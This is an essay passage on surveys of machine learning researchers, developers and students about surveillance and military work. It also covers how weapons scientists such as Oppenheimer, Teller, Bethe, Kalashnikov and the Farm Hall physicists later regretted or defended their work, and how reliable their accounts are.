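In September and October 2019, about a year after the Maven protest, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers about military and intelligence work (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Twenty percent strongly opposed other researchers developing surveillance tools for their country's intelligence agencies, compared with 58 percent for weapons that choose and fire at targets on their own and 6 percent for military logistics.

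The survey then asked those who opposed surveillance work what they would do if their own organization took it up. Most said they would avoid the project, raise their concerns with a superior and sign a petition. Only 4 percent said they would do nothing. But they were answering a hypothetical question, shortly after Google employees had won a victory. Four-fifths of the respondents also worked in universities, where refusing a project is less risky than in a company.

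Researchers in the survey also rated how important it was to prevent AI surveillance from violating civil liberties, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those with first degrees from China averaged 2.10, slightly above "somewhat important", compared with 2.50 for those with American degrees and 2.81 for those with European ones. The groups were small, and the Chinese one had 27 people, many of whom probably worked abroad.

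A later survey found much less resistance. In mid-2024, Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley for *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). They asked what the developers would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or escalate the issue. More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

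The two surveys used different questions and sampled different people, so they do not show that attitudes hardened between 2019 and 2024. The 2024 example is also mild, since governments can use many ordinary security features for surveillance. A developer might reasonably build a login system that keeps criminals out and also records who has logged in. But the developers were told that the work would restrict people's freedoms, and most still said they would do it.

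### The students

The fullest evidence about people entering the industry comes from the survey by Abdalla and colleagues of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job search, with 1 as the most important. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the listed considerations, at 5.01. Sixty-five percent of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

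A low rank does not mean that the students had no standards. Someone may care about pay in every job and about ethics only in the few that raise a problem. The researchers therefore also asked what the students would do about particular harms. These are the answers about companies known to invade people's privacy, from 73 final-year students and recent graduates:

| Answer | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|
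| This does not concern me | 22% |
| I would avoid teams known to take part directly, but apply to others | 36% |
| I would avoid teams that may take part, but apply to others | 21% |
| I would not apply to the company at all | 22% |

More than half chose one of the middle answers, which in effect turn "I only write one component" into a rule for choosing jobs. The rule is defensible, because a person who works on maps is less responsible for tracking than the person who builds the tracker. But applicants can follow it only if they can find out which teams take part, and Google employees said in 2018 that they could not find this out.

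The survey also asked which answer best described most graduates looking for work. Only 1 percent thought that the typical graduate would refuse to apply to a company that invades privacy. The researchers conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. The figures do not quite show that, because only 22 percent said they would refuse themselves, so refusal was not the typical view.

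When asked to explain their answers, 18 percent of students gave explanations that the researchers coded as moral disengagement, such as playing down the harm. As with Bandura's questionnaires, this category may include some people who simply disagree. The researchers did put students who called military work an honor in a separate group. Those students were defending the work without excusing themselves.

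When students had expressed concern about a practice but had applied to a company involved in it, the researchers showed them examples of what the company had done. Only 55 percent then said they were less likely to apply. Seventeen students had such a conflict over privacy, and 11 of them had already known something about the company's conduct. Some said that lawmakers or managers were responsible, or that the company would hire someone else. Many of those concerned about privacy said that salary and prestige mattered more. One wrote that the pay and benefits were "miles ahead" of those elsewhere.

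That student was not rationalizing, since they admitted a conflict and said how they resolved it. Others said they desperately needed work, at a time when youth unemployment in Canada was 14.5 percent, and such need can excuse a person but doesn't make the work any better.

The survey was small and relied on volunteers, and the researchers call for a larger one. A student who helped with it asked not to be named in the acknowledgments, fearing that work on a paper about ethics and politics in the workplace would harm their career.

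## What people came to regret, and when

Some software developers told Miklian and Hoelscher that they regretted the social impact of a project. They could have meant that they wished they had refused the work, that they wished their company had used it differently, or only that they were sorry about how it turned out. Interviewers have asked weapons scientists about regret for decades, and the scientists' answers show that people can have one of these regrets without the others.

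### Kinds of regret

Regret is the wish that one had acted differently or that things had turned out differently. Remorse adds the belief that one did wrong. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on uranium for the Manhattan Project and later became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, drew this distinction in a 1985 interview that the San Diego Reader published decades later. He looked back on Hiroshima "not with remorse, but with regret". He thought it was too bad that the bombing had been necessary, but did not doubt that it was.

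Anyone could regret the war as York did, but only the person who did a deed can feel agent-regret about it. Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1976 with the example of a lorry driver who, while driving carefully, kills a child who runs into the road. Everyone may regret the death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. He was not at fault, so he has no reason to feel guilty. Williams thought other people would be right to tell him this, but would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

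Philosophers have usually assumed that a driver who accidentally kills a child regrets what he did because he regrets the child's death. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz argues that people can regret their own part in something without regretting the result. He imagines a marksman in a firing squad who believes the convict deserved to die but later wishes he had not been the one to kill him. Firing squads have often loaded one rifle with a blank so that each man can tell himself he didn't fire a fatal shot. Wojtowicz points out that this makes sense only if the men might mind their own role, since the blank doesn't help someone who objects to the execution itself.

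Wojtowicz accepts that the marksman may simply have discovered that he did not want the convict dead, but sees no reason to think that this is always the explanation. A physicist who worked on the bomb could likewise believe that bombing Hiroshima saved lives and still wish that somebody else had built the weapon, so his regret would not show that he thought the bombing was wrong.

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral standards. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea in the 1990s from his work with American Vietnam veterans, and he emphasized betrayal by a person in authority. Later clinicians extended the idea to people's own actions. Moral injury is more severe than agent-regret, which a person can feel for an afternoon after breaking a friend's vase.

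Seth Neddermeyer may be the nearest case of a physicist harmed by regret, though it would be rash to diagnose anyone from interview transcripts. He did the first experiments on implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Teller’s Interview*, a reporter told Teller in 1986 that Neddermeyer had "profound regrets" and no longer wanted to talk to anyone about the bomb. Neddermeyer was also very ill with Parkinson's disease, which may explain part of his silence.

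### What they wished had been different

Some people regretted helping to start the work. In 1954 Albert Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter to Roosevelt about the bomb had been a great mistake, but that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification. These statements are consistent, because a person can have a good reason for doing something and later, knowing more, wish he had not done it.

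Others regretted staying. Robert Wilson wished he had left Los Alamos when Germany was beaten, though he did not blame himself for joining a race against the Nazis.

William Nierenberg regretted how the government used the bomb. In the spring of 1945 he was a 26-year-old graduate student at Oak Ridge who had seen production figures and knew what the weapon could do. He wrote a long statement asking the government to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese off their coast before using it on them, and took it around to colleagues his age. He did not know that scientists in Chicago were circulating a similar petition. Forty years later he said, "War is hell and I don't regret my work," though he still thought that using the bomb had raised a moral problem.

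Glenn Seaborg held a similar position. He defended building the bomb when he spoke to the Academy of Achievement, but he had also sat on Franck's committee, which wanted a demonstration first. Blaming only a weapon's use is convenient for the scientists who built it, because other people decided to use it. But Nierenberg and Seaborg had both objected before Hiroshima, so the convenience proves little in their case.

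Edward Teller regretted not speaking up in 1945 about the use of the bomb. In *Questions of using the bomb*, a 1996 recording, he said that the matter had "either bothered me too much or not enough" at the time. He wished he had told Oppenheimer that scientists should present the alternatives, even if they had no business deciding how to use the bomb. That would have been good advice for the Scientific Panel, but Teller's letter to Szilard suggests that he was less opposed to using the bomb than he later remembered.

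### "The physicists have known sin"

The most famous statement of regret about the bomb is hard to place under any of these headings. In a 1947 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), Oppenheimer said that in a crude sense "the physicists have known sin" and could not lose this knowledge. Time magazine reported that he had "frankly admitted" science's sense of guilt.

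Oppenheimer spoke of deep trouble and moral concern among his colleagues, but he did not say they should have refused the work. Later in the lecture he said that scientists could take only a very modest responsibility for the fruits of their research, and that their efforts to do so had been ineffective. He thought a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity and vigor of his science.

He also explained why the bomb troubled physicists more than their other war work did. He thought most historians would agree that radar had done more to decide the war, but he doubted that working on it would have caused the same distress. The physics of the bomb had come directly from the physicists' own laboratories and journals. They had suggested the weapon, supported it and largely built it, and its use had shown mercilessly how inhuman modern war was.

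These are reasons for agent-regret, because they concern how close the physicists were to the harm, not whether they had chosen badly. But "sin", Oppenheimer's most memorable word, usually implies fault, so it went further than his argument. York recalled that Ernest Lawrence, who had directed York's wartime work, replied that he had never done anything that made him know sin.

When Oppenheimer visited Tokyo in 1960, he told reporters that he did not regret having had something to do with the technical success of the bomb. He said he did feel bad, but no worse that night than the night before. This was consistent with what he had said in 1947. In a November 1945 speech, which Los Alamos later reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos*, he had listed the reasons people gave for the work, including fear of the enemy, curiosity and a sense of adventure. He believed they were all true and thought he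 had given each of them himself at some time. He also believed that a scientist cannot stop such work, which left him little reason to wish that he had refused.

### Morrison and Bethe

The physicist Philip Morrison was a technical adviser at meetings about targets for the atomic bomb. He later rode to the test site with the plutonium core, then led the team on the Pacific island of Tinian that prepared the core for Nagasaki. In the *Phillip Morrison Interview* (1999), he said that he kept trying to get the committee to give the Japanese a proper warning, but that nobody would consider it, especially the military.

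A few weeks after the bombing he went to Hiroshima to measure the radioactivity. He saw hundreds of people with radiation sickness lying on the railway platform, which he called "the most wrenching sight". Doctors could give them only palliatives, mostly hot water. But he was most impressed by how much Hiroshima looked, on the ground, like Tokyo, Osaka and dozens of other cities that American bombers had burned, even though a single plane had destroyed it. There was a limit to how many bombers a country could build, but it could build tens of thousands of atomic bombs.

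Morrison concluded that the world could survive one small nuclear war but not a second, larger one. In late 1945 he spent as much time in Washington as at Los Alamos, working on the future control of atomic energy. He left the laboratory in 1946 because he knew he would not be compatible with its aims, and he argued for disarmament for the rest of his career. According to Time's *What the Physicist Saw*, he had felt the bomb was needed to end the war. By 1999 he was less sure, because what he saw in Japan had suggested that the country had nearly run out of resources. He said the bomb had opened the door to "a dreadful corridor" and that the buildup of weapons had to stop, but he did not say he wished he had never joined the bomb project.

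Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was prouder of the wartime work. Late in life he still liked to talk about a part of the plutonium bomb he had helped design, according to Garwin and Gottfried's *Hans in War and Peace*. But shortly after leaving Los Alamos, he and his wife Rose estimated that they had five, maybe ten, years before nuclear war devastated the world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*.

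Bethe opposed the development of the hydrogen bomb but later played an important part in developing it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*. In *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, written in 1995 when he was 88, he said he felt "the most intense relief" that nobody had used the weapons since the war, and horror that countries had built a hundred times more of them than anyone at Los Alamos could have imagined. He asked scientists everywhere to stop developing and making nuclear weapons, and in April 1997 he urged President Clinton to rule out research on new ones (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997)).

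A scientist could consistently defend the first bombs and oppose the later ones, because fear of Hitler and the wish to end the war with Japan could justify a few weapons but not tens of thousands. A critic could answer that the first bombs made the rest likely, and that Franck's committee had predicted an arms race before Hiroshima. Bethe may not have imagined how many weapons would be built, but he could have foreseen the race. Like Morrison, he responded to his part in it mainly by trying to limit what came next.

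### Galston and Kalashnikov

As a doctoral student in the 1940s, Arthur Galston found a chemical that made soybeans flower sooner but, in excess, made them drop their leaves. He had not set out to make a weapon. Military researchers who later wanted to strip the vegetation that hid an enemy used his chemical as a model for Agent Orange, a different substance that American planes sprayed over Vietnam, according to the University of Illinois' *Arthur W. Galston* (2004).

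Galston told the university that he "was immediately concerned" when he learned of the military's interest, because he found chemical warfare repellent even against plants. He campaigned against the spraying. A study he led in 1967 reached no firm conclusions about Agent Orange but advised that continued use might be harmful. The Defense Department then responded to his charges with a study that confirmed a link to birth defects, and President Nixon halted the spraying in 1970, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine. Galston later taught bioethics, and told the reporter Lambeck that it was "a matter of conscience" for the United States to help repair the damage.

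He resembles Williams's driver, although he was further from the harm, because other people deliberately turned his discovery into a weapon. Nobody could reasonably fault him for studying soybeans. In his recorded words, he expresses disgust at how his discovery was used and concern about the country's responsibility, but no wish that he had chosen another research topic. Still, he seems to have felt that his connection to Agent Orange gave him a special reason to oppose it, and a person can accept such a reason without admitting any fault.

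Mikhail Kalashnikov developed the AK-47 rifle after seeing how badly the Red Army lacked arms in the Second World War, and insurgents around the world came to use it. According to Fox News, he said for years that he had made it to defend his country and could not be blamed for what others did with it.

Shortly before he died in December 2013, Kalashnikov wrote to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, that his "spiritual pain is unbearable". He kept asking himself whether he was guilty of the deaths his rifle had caused, "even if they were enemies" (HuffPost, 2014). He had first entered a church at 91 and was later baptized. Reports disagree on whether he wrote the letter in 2012 or 2013. The church confirmed that it had received the letter, but nobody independently confirmed that it was authentic, according to Millennium Post's *Kalashnikov was not unaffected by deaths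 from rifle* (2014).

The patriarch replied that responsibility lay not with the inventor but with the ill-intentioned people who misused the weapon (Interfax's *Patriarch tells Kalashnikov he is not responsible for deaths of people killed* (2014)). Kalashnikov had used this defense himself, but it did not fully answer him, because he had also asked about enemies, soldiers whom the rifle had killed as he intended. The church's spokesman came closer to an answer when he said that the church supports those who create weapons to protect the fatherland.

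### Two who had no regrets

Harold Agnew was 24 when he flew over Hiroshima in a plane that measured the force of the explosion. He later directed Los Alamos for nine years. When an interviewer asked in 1985 whether he regretted his part, he answered, "Are you kidding? No way!" Every 6 August he telephoned old colleagues, and they told each other that the Japanese had deserved it.

Agnew gave his reasons more fully in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Harold Agnew's Interview (1992)*. Friends of his had died in the war. The New Mexico National Guard had been in the Philippines when Japan invaded, and its men had gone through the Bataan Death March, in which Japanese troops killed many of their prisoners. Agnew said that fewer than a quarter of the prisoners held by Japan survived. About 60 percent of the American prisoners actually survived, still a far lower rate than in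 German camps. He also believed that ending the war quickly had saved American, Japanese and Chinese lives.

Agnew had wanted to beat the Japanese. "My objective was not saving lives," he said. It is hard to accuse him of rationalizing, since he could have given the more respectable reason and didn't. But his anger at the Japanese army could not justify killing the children of Hiroshima, and a Japanese physicist who had lost friends in the firebombing of Tokyo could have given the same reason for bombing an American city. The claim about saving lives is a much better justification for the bombing, though it was not his motive.

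Agnew thought the scientists who wanted a demonstration were mostly refugees from Europe who knew people murdered by the Nazis but nobody fighting in the Pacific, so they had second thoughts once Germany surrendered. This may explain part of the difference, but it does not apply to Wilson, who came from Wyoming.

Teller did not regret his weapons work and called the question of regret "one of the most idiotic questions". He thought somebody was bound to build the atomic bomb, and he was glad the United States had done so before the Nazis or the Soviets. CBS News reported that he also believed nuclear weapons had prevented another global war. He thought only a "false sense of pride" could lead a scientist to regret such work, because regret made sense only for people who imagined they could have changed the course of events. The physicist Eugene Wigner had given the same interviewer a similar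 answer, saying that nobody could change the past and that they had been terribly afraid of a German bomb.

Teller felt the same about the hydrogen bomb. In a 1998 essay he wrote that he had mostly wanted to continue in pure science, but the arrest of friends in the Soviet Union, such as the physicist Lev Landau, had made him determined to protect the United States (Physics World's *Teller has no regrets over bomb* (1998)).

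Teller's claim about pride applies the replaceability argument to regret, but he did not use that argument consistently. He regretted failing to collect signatures for Szilard's petition, although it never reached Truman and more signatures would probably have made no difference. He also said he could not abandon the work because others had backed away and practically nobody was left to do it. If so, he was not replaceable, at least in the United States, and he did change the course of events. His strongest reason for having no regrets is therefore his belief that the weapons kept the peace, because if he was right, he changed events for the better.

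It is hard to say how common his view was. York thought that people had greatly overstated the remorse over the bomb, and that almost no one said they would refuse if they had a second chance, but he was relying on his impression of his colleagues, not a count. None of the five scientists in the 1985 interviews regretted working on the bomb, but two, Nierenberg and the physicist John Clark, questioned at least one of the bombings. All five had successful careers in science or defense, and several ran large institutions. People who had benefited from the project may have had less reason to regret it, or more reason to deny regretting it.

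### What sets regret off

Seeing the harm affected some people, but it did not always make them regret the work. Otto Hahn felt ashamed when he watched gassed Russian soldiers die, and Morrison was still describing his memories more than fifty years later. Clark stood in the ruins of Hiroshima the month after the bombing and found the damage unbelievable, but still thought the bombing "one-hundred percent justified". Agnew saw the city burn from the air and met survivors on Japanese television in 2005. The physicist Wilson, in *Raymond Wilson’s Comment on Harold Agnew’s Interview with Hibakusha in 2005*, thought that Agnew had carried the attack on Pearl Harbor in his mind until he died. People who already blame the victims' side for the war can also blame that side for the terrible suffering they see.

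A change in how the work is used has a clearer effect, because it removes the reason people gave for doing it. Galston objected as soon as he learned what the military wanted, and former Palantir employees condemned the company when its government work no longer matched what they had believed when they joined. Clark developed doubts about Nagasaki only "much later", and he did not extend them to Hiroshima. He could separate the bombings because a second bomb three days after the first needed its own justification.

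Leaving the group seems to make people more likely to regret the work, but doubts about the work may also lead them to leave. Oppenheimer and Morrison left Los Alamos and became critics of the arms race, while Agnew stayed and defended its weapons. Morrison, however, left because he already disagreed with the laboratory's direction. Ted Taylor is better evidence that leaving can lead to regret, since he changed his mind years after he stopped designing bombs there.

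Age has no consistent effect on regret. Kalashnikov wrote to the patriarch in his nineties, and Bethe made his appeal at 88. Teller was 90 when he wrote that he was not sorry, and Agnew said the same in his sixties and seventies. Old people have less to lose by criticizing a former employer, and they may think more about death and judgment, but they have also had longer to settle on a story about their lives.

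Public opinion may influence what people say more than what they feel. Hugh Bradner, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that hardly anyone voiced anguish about the bomb at the time, and that "only gradually did it become popular to wear sackcloth". The Franck Report and the Chicago petition show that some scientists did have doubts in 1945, but the public mood later changed. When Agnew went home to Denver after the war, his friends thought his work was great, and the Denver Post printed his picture. By 1992 he felt that Americans had been on the defensive about Hiroshima for years. Scientists would have found it easier to express private doubts in 1985 than in 1945, but they would also have faced more pressure to claim doubts they didn't have.

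### Actions and inactions

In 1994 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed that people in general regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. In one study, participants read about two students who each considered moving to another college. One moved and the other stayed, and both were unhappy with the result. About three-quarters of participants thought the student who had moved would regret the decision more at first, but nearly two-thirds thought the one who had stayed would regret it more in the long run. When Gilovich and Medvec asked people about their own lives, most regretted things they had not done more than things they had done.

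They suggested several reasons why people regret inaction for longer than action. People work harder to repair the damage from a bad action than from a missed chance. The harm from an action is limited to what actually happened, but people can keep imagining what they missed. The fears that once held someone back also look smaller with time, so he can no longer understand why he did nothing. Wilson said he could no longer understand why he had not left Los Alamos.

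In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 Americans. They found the pattern, though weaker, in three of the studies but not in the fourth. The tendency is probably real but modest.

The finding that people come to regret inaction more than action seems to fit the physicists. Wilson regretted not leaving, Feynman thought he had done wrong by not reconsidering, and Teller regretted not speaking up. But the psychologists mostly studied choices about things like education and love, in which people had let themselves down, whereas the physicists had helped to kill other people. The line between action and inaction is also blurred for them, because a scientist who "failed to leave" kept going to the laboratory to build a bomb. It may be easier to regret not leaving than to regret the work itself, and easier still to regret not protesting, because a man who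 says he should have signed a petition shows good intentions without questioning the value of his work.

### If the bomb had never been dropped

If Japan had surrendered in July 1945, just after the first test, the scientists would have made the same choices for the same reasons, but nobody would have died at Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes it as a conflict between two beliefs that most people hold. One is that we can judge people only for what they control. The other is that results matter, so we blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose bullet missed because the victim happened to trip.

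One solution is that luck affects what people are responsible for, but not how much they deserve blame. On this view, the scientists who built the bomb share responsibility for deaths they would not have caused if Japan had surrendered earlier, but those deaths do not make them worse people. Their agent-regret would then be reasonable only because people died, since they could not regret helping to kill people who had not been killed.

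James Conant comes close to this imagined case, since no army ever used the gas he produced, and he still defended the work in old age. But he might have defended it even if it had been used, as Haber defended gas that had killed thousands. Among the scientists who designed later nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war, Taylor wished that he had not done the work and Teller did not. So whether a weapon was used does not by itself determine whether the people who worked on it regret it.

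Some of the bomb scientists would have had regrets even if Japan had surrendered in July. Franck's committee feared an arms race, and one would probably have followed the test even if the bomb had never been used on Japan. Bethe was horrified by the size of the arsenals, which held weapons that nobody had fired. Feynman blamed himself for having stopped thinking after Germany fell, and he would have done so even if Japan had surrendered before the bomb was ready. The regrets about how the government used the weapon depended most on luck.

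Whether people regret their work also depends on who dies and how visibly. Radar helped American bombers find Japanese cities at night, and conventional bombing killed more people in Japan than the lowest estimates of deaths from the atomic bombs. Yet Oppenheimer was probably right that radar alone would not have troubled physicists so much. Radar's engineers could truthfully tell themselves that it had also protected ships and detected enemy aircraft, and no single explosion connected their work to the deaths.

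Thomas Nagel, who developed the problem of moral luck alongside Williams, also described circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations people face. The German physicists who studied uranium during the war had no bombing like Hiroshima's to regret, because their government never committed to building a bomb. Some of them may have been relieved, and some may have done what they could to avoid building one. Others might have built one with Oppenheimer's budget, and would then have been as responsible as anyone at Los Alamos.

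## How far later accounts can be trusted

Most accounts of why scientists built weapons, and whether they regretted it, come from memory, often from people who were old and had reputations to protect. The evidence is better for the German physicists who never built a bomb, because British microphones recorded them in the summer of 1945 as they worked out how to explain their failure.

### The evening of 6 August 1945

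From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly listened to their conversations. The ten included Otto Hahn, the chemist who had helped discover fission; Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German uranium project; and his protégé Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. In June 1942 the project's scientists had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take them at least three to five years with the resources they had. The German government gave up on a bomb but kept paying for work on a reactor, which the scientists called an "engine".

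The fullest record of what happened when the German physicists heard about Hiroshima is German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Shortly before dinner on 6 August, Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bombing. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and that he had contemplated suicide when he first realized what his discovery could do. Rittner calmed him with a good deal of alcohol, and Hahn then went down to dinner and told the others the news.

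The German scientists did not believe the report of the atomic bombing. Heisenberg asked whether it had mentioned uranium and suggested "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. Hahn told his colleagues that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, they were all second-raters. Weizsäcker called the bombing madness. Heisenberg replied that one could equally call it the quickest way of ending the war, and Hahn said this consoled him.

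The official announcement at nine o'clock ended their disbelief, and they began to explain why they had not built a bomb themselves, starting with the scale of the work. Paul Harteck, a chemist who had worked on separating uranium isotopes, said they could never have employed 56,000 workers. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men.

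Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". He said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war. Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed."

Weizsäcker himself did not keep to this explanation. The same evening he said that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, but also that with an earlier start they might have had one by the winter of 1944–45. He presented a flattering claim as an admission, urging the others not to make excuses and to "admit that we didn't want to succeed".

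Late that night Erich Bagge, one of the younger physicists, reminded him of a meeting in Berlin in September 1939 at which two senior physicists had insisted that the work must be done. Weizsäcker said half of those present had been against it, and Harteck thought a third of those who understood the subject had been. Bagge told another colleague that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker "but not for all of us".

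By the next day Weizsäcker was saying history would record that the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war" while the Germans, under Hitler, had produced a workable engine. The Germans had not produced one, since none of their reactors ever sustained a chain reaction. In less than a day the explanation had changed from a shortage of workers to the moral superiority of German physics.

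### The agreed version

Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that on 8 August the group agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work, which stated that a bomb had not appeared feasible with the technical means available in Germany.

The answer that a bomb had not been feasible suited two audiences. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project at the end of the war, feared that people at home would accuse the scientists of sabotage. The Allies were more likely to ask why the scientists had worked for Hitler at all. Gerlach told Hahn that they could say among themselves that they had not tried hard enough, but not in front of Englishmen.

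Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate who had opposed the Nazis, was also at Farm Hall. He had done no uranium research, so he had nothing of his own to excuse. *Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, quotes a 1959 letter in which he recalled that the scientists had developed a *Lesart*, or "version", in conversation at the table. In this version, they had not wanted the bomb, either because they could not have finished it in time or because they simply did not want to have it. He wrote that Weizsäcker had led these discussions and Heisenberg had mostly been silent, and added, "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view."

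Laue's memory was unreliable on that last point. The historian Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* quotes a letter that Laue sent to his son on 7 August 1945, the day after the news. Laue wrote that the physicists had lacked resources and had not believed a bomb could be built soon, but also that "basically none of us wanted to place such a weapon into Hitler's hands". Fourteen years later he did not remember hearing the last argument, though he had passed it on himself. He may have come to think it insincere, or have been remembering only the conversations at the table.

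### What had they intended?

After the British released the transcripts in 1992, writers with opposite views of what the German scientists had wanted found support in them, although many people had expected them to settle the question. Most historians thought the transcripts confirmed Walker's earlier conclusion that German officials and scientists had not expected a bomb in time for the war, and that the scientists had not conspired to keep one from Hitler. Thomas Powers portrayed Heisenberg as a resister who had denied Hitler the bomb, while Paul Lawrence Rose judged him morally equivalent to the worst of the Nazis. Manfred Popp, a German physicist, argued that the Germans had not known how to build one.

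It matters what the scientists knew, because they could have withheld a bomb design only if they had one. On the night of 6 August, Heisenberg told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of pure uranium-235, and said that "quite honestly I have never worked it out". Bernstein and Cassidy point out that his own figures implied 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. They find it absurd to think that he understood the matter better and was hiding it from Hahn.

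Walker is more generous, and attributes much of the confusion that night to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. He also writes that Heisenberg did not fully understand bomb physics in the summer of 1942, but that nobody in Britain or the United States did either. Reviewing the book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) disagrees, arguing that the Allies knew far more. He notes that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had already considered the problem of critical mass in Britain in March 1940.

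Weizsäcker's own conduct also counts against him. In 1940 he suggested to the army's weapons bureau that element 93, which a reactor would produce, could serve as an explosive. Bernstein and Cassidy ask why he would have volunteered this if he opposed a bomb. His defenders could answer that he changed his mind later, and the 1940 proposal doesn't rule that out. But at Farm Hall he claimed that all the physicists had refused on principle, and two of those physicists, Hahn and Bagge, rejected this at once.

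Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that "at the bottom of my heart" he had been glad to be working on an engine rather than a bomb. He may well have been, but that doesn't show that he brought the decision about. A later account he gave, on the website of Haigerloch, the town where his group carried out its last reactor experiment, is less noble and easier to believe. He said the physicists had felt from the beginning that the war would probably end before anyone could make atomic explosives. He also said the government's slogan was to use physics for warfare, and that they had turned it around and used warfare for physics.

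### The limits of the transcripts

The Farm Hall transcripts are incomplete. The British recorded the conversations on shellac disks, transcribed the parts they thought important and then reused the disks, so nobody can hear whether a remark was a joke. Apart from a few passages, only English translations survive, so nobody can check most doubtful words against the German. Some of the most quoted moments, including Hahn's initial distress, survive only in Rittner's summary.

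The ten scientists may also have guessed that someone was listening. In an exchange that The New York Review of Books reprints, the physicist Kurt Diebner wondered whether there were microphones in the house. Heisenberg laughed and said the British did not know "the real Gestapo methods". But the scientists also quarreled, accused one another of sabotage and admitted ignorance of basic bomb physics. Gerlach said he had told Nazi officials that a politician who possessed such an engine could achieve anything he wanted. People trying to impress the British would probably not have talked this way.

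### Testing Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat published his reasons for leaving Los Alamos in 1985, about forty years after he left, and little survives from the time to check them against. He had packed his research notes and correspondence in a box, which disappeared from the train between Washington and New York. The catalogue of his papers in Cambridge University Library's *Nuclear physics and medical physics research* lists only a small group from his work at Los Alamos.

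Security officers had made Rotblat say that he was leaving out of worry about his wife. A wartime document that mentioned only her would therefore not refute his account, and neither would the lack of one that mentioned the German bomb. Allowing for this is fair to Rotblat, but it makes his account very hard to test.

Some details of Rotblat's story can be checked. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, compared it with the general's appointment book in a discussion below Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so he could have been at the dinner where Rotblat heard him say that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviets. But Rotblat was in Groves's office in Washington on 25 February, before he went to Los Alamos, so his later statement that he arrived in January must be wrong.

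Norris also found that Groves was not convinced until late November or early December that Germany had no bomb. Rotblat said that Chadwick, the head of the British team, had told him this in October. When the historian Martin Sherwin questioned the date, Rotblat replied, "Of course I am sure." He may have had the month wrong, or Chadwick may have passed on earlier, weaker intelligence. The mistakes do not bear on his motive, but they show that he could be certain about a date and still be wrong.

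Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, raises a more serious doubt. According to Wellerstein, Brown argues that Rotblat was actually pushed out. French scientists attached to the project wanted to go home to Paris, which caused a row between the British and the Americans. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship.

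However, the row surfaced in December 1944, and by his own account Rotblat had already asked to leave. He also said that Chadwick had been unhappy about the request. Both accounts could be partly true if Rotblat asked to leave for his own reasons and his departure then became convenient. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics of Rotblat's return to Liverpool. Brown describes the circumstances as far more complicated than Rotblat's "moralistic account", but "no less noble".

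Rotblat warned readers of his 1985 account that he had left out personal elements, and that the omission did not mean they were unimportant. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive are inconsistent with parts of his account.

He continued to do atomic work after he left Los Alamos. His papers include post-war work on Tube Alloys, the British code name for the atomic project, and according to Brown he went on teaching physicists who he knew would join the British program. He decided to leave academic nuclear physics and campaign against the weapons only after Hiroshima. This contradicts the popular story that he renounced the bomb in 1944, but not his own account, which was that his reason for being at Los Alamos had ceased to exist.

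Rotblat's account of his motive is credible on the whole. According to *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), a biography, he later decided that his original argument for building the bomb, that it would deter Hitler, had been wrong, because Hitler would have used such a weapon whatever the consequences. If Rotblat had invented this motive later, he would probably have chosen an argument he still believed.

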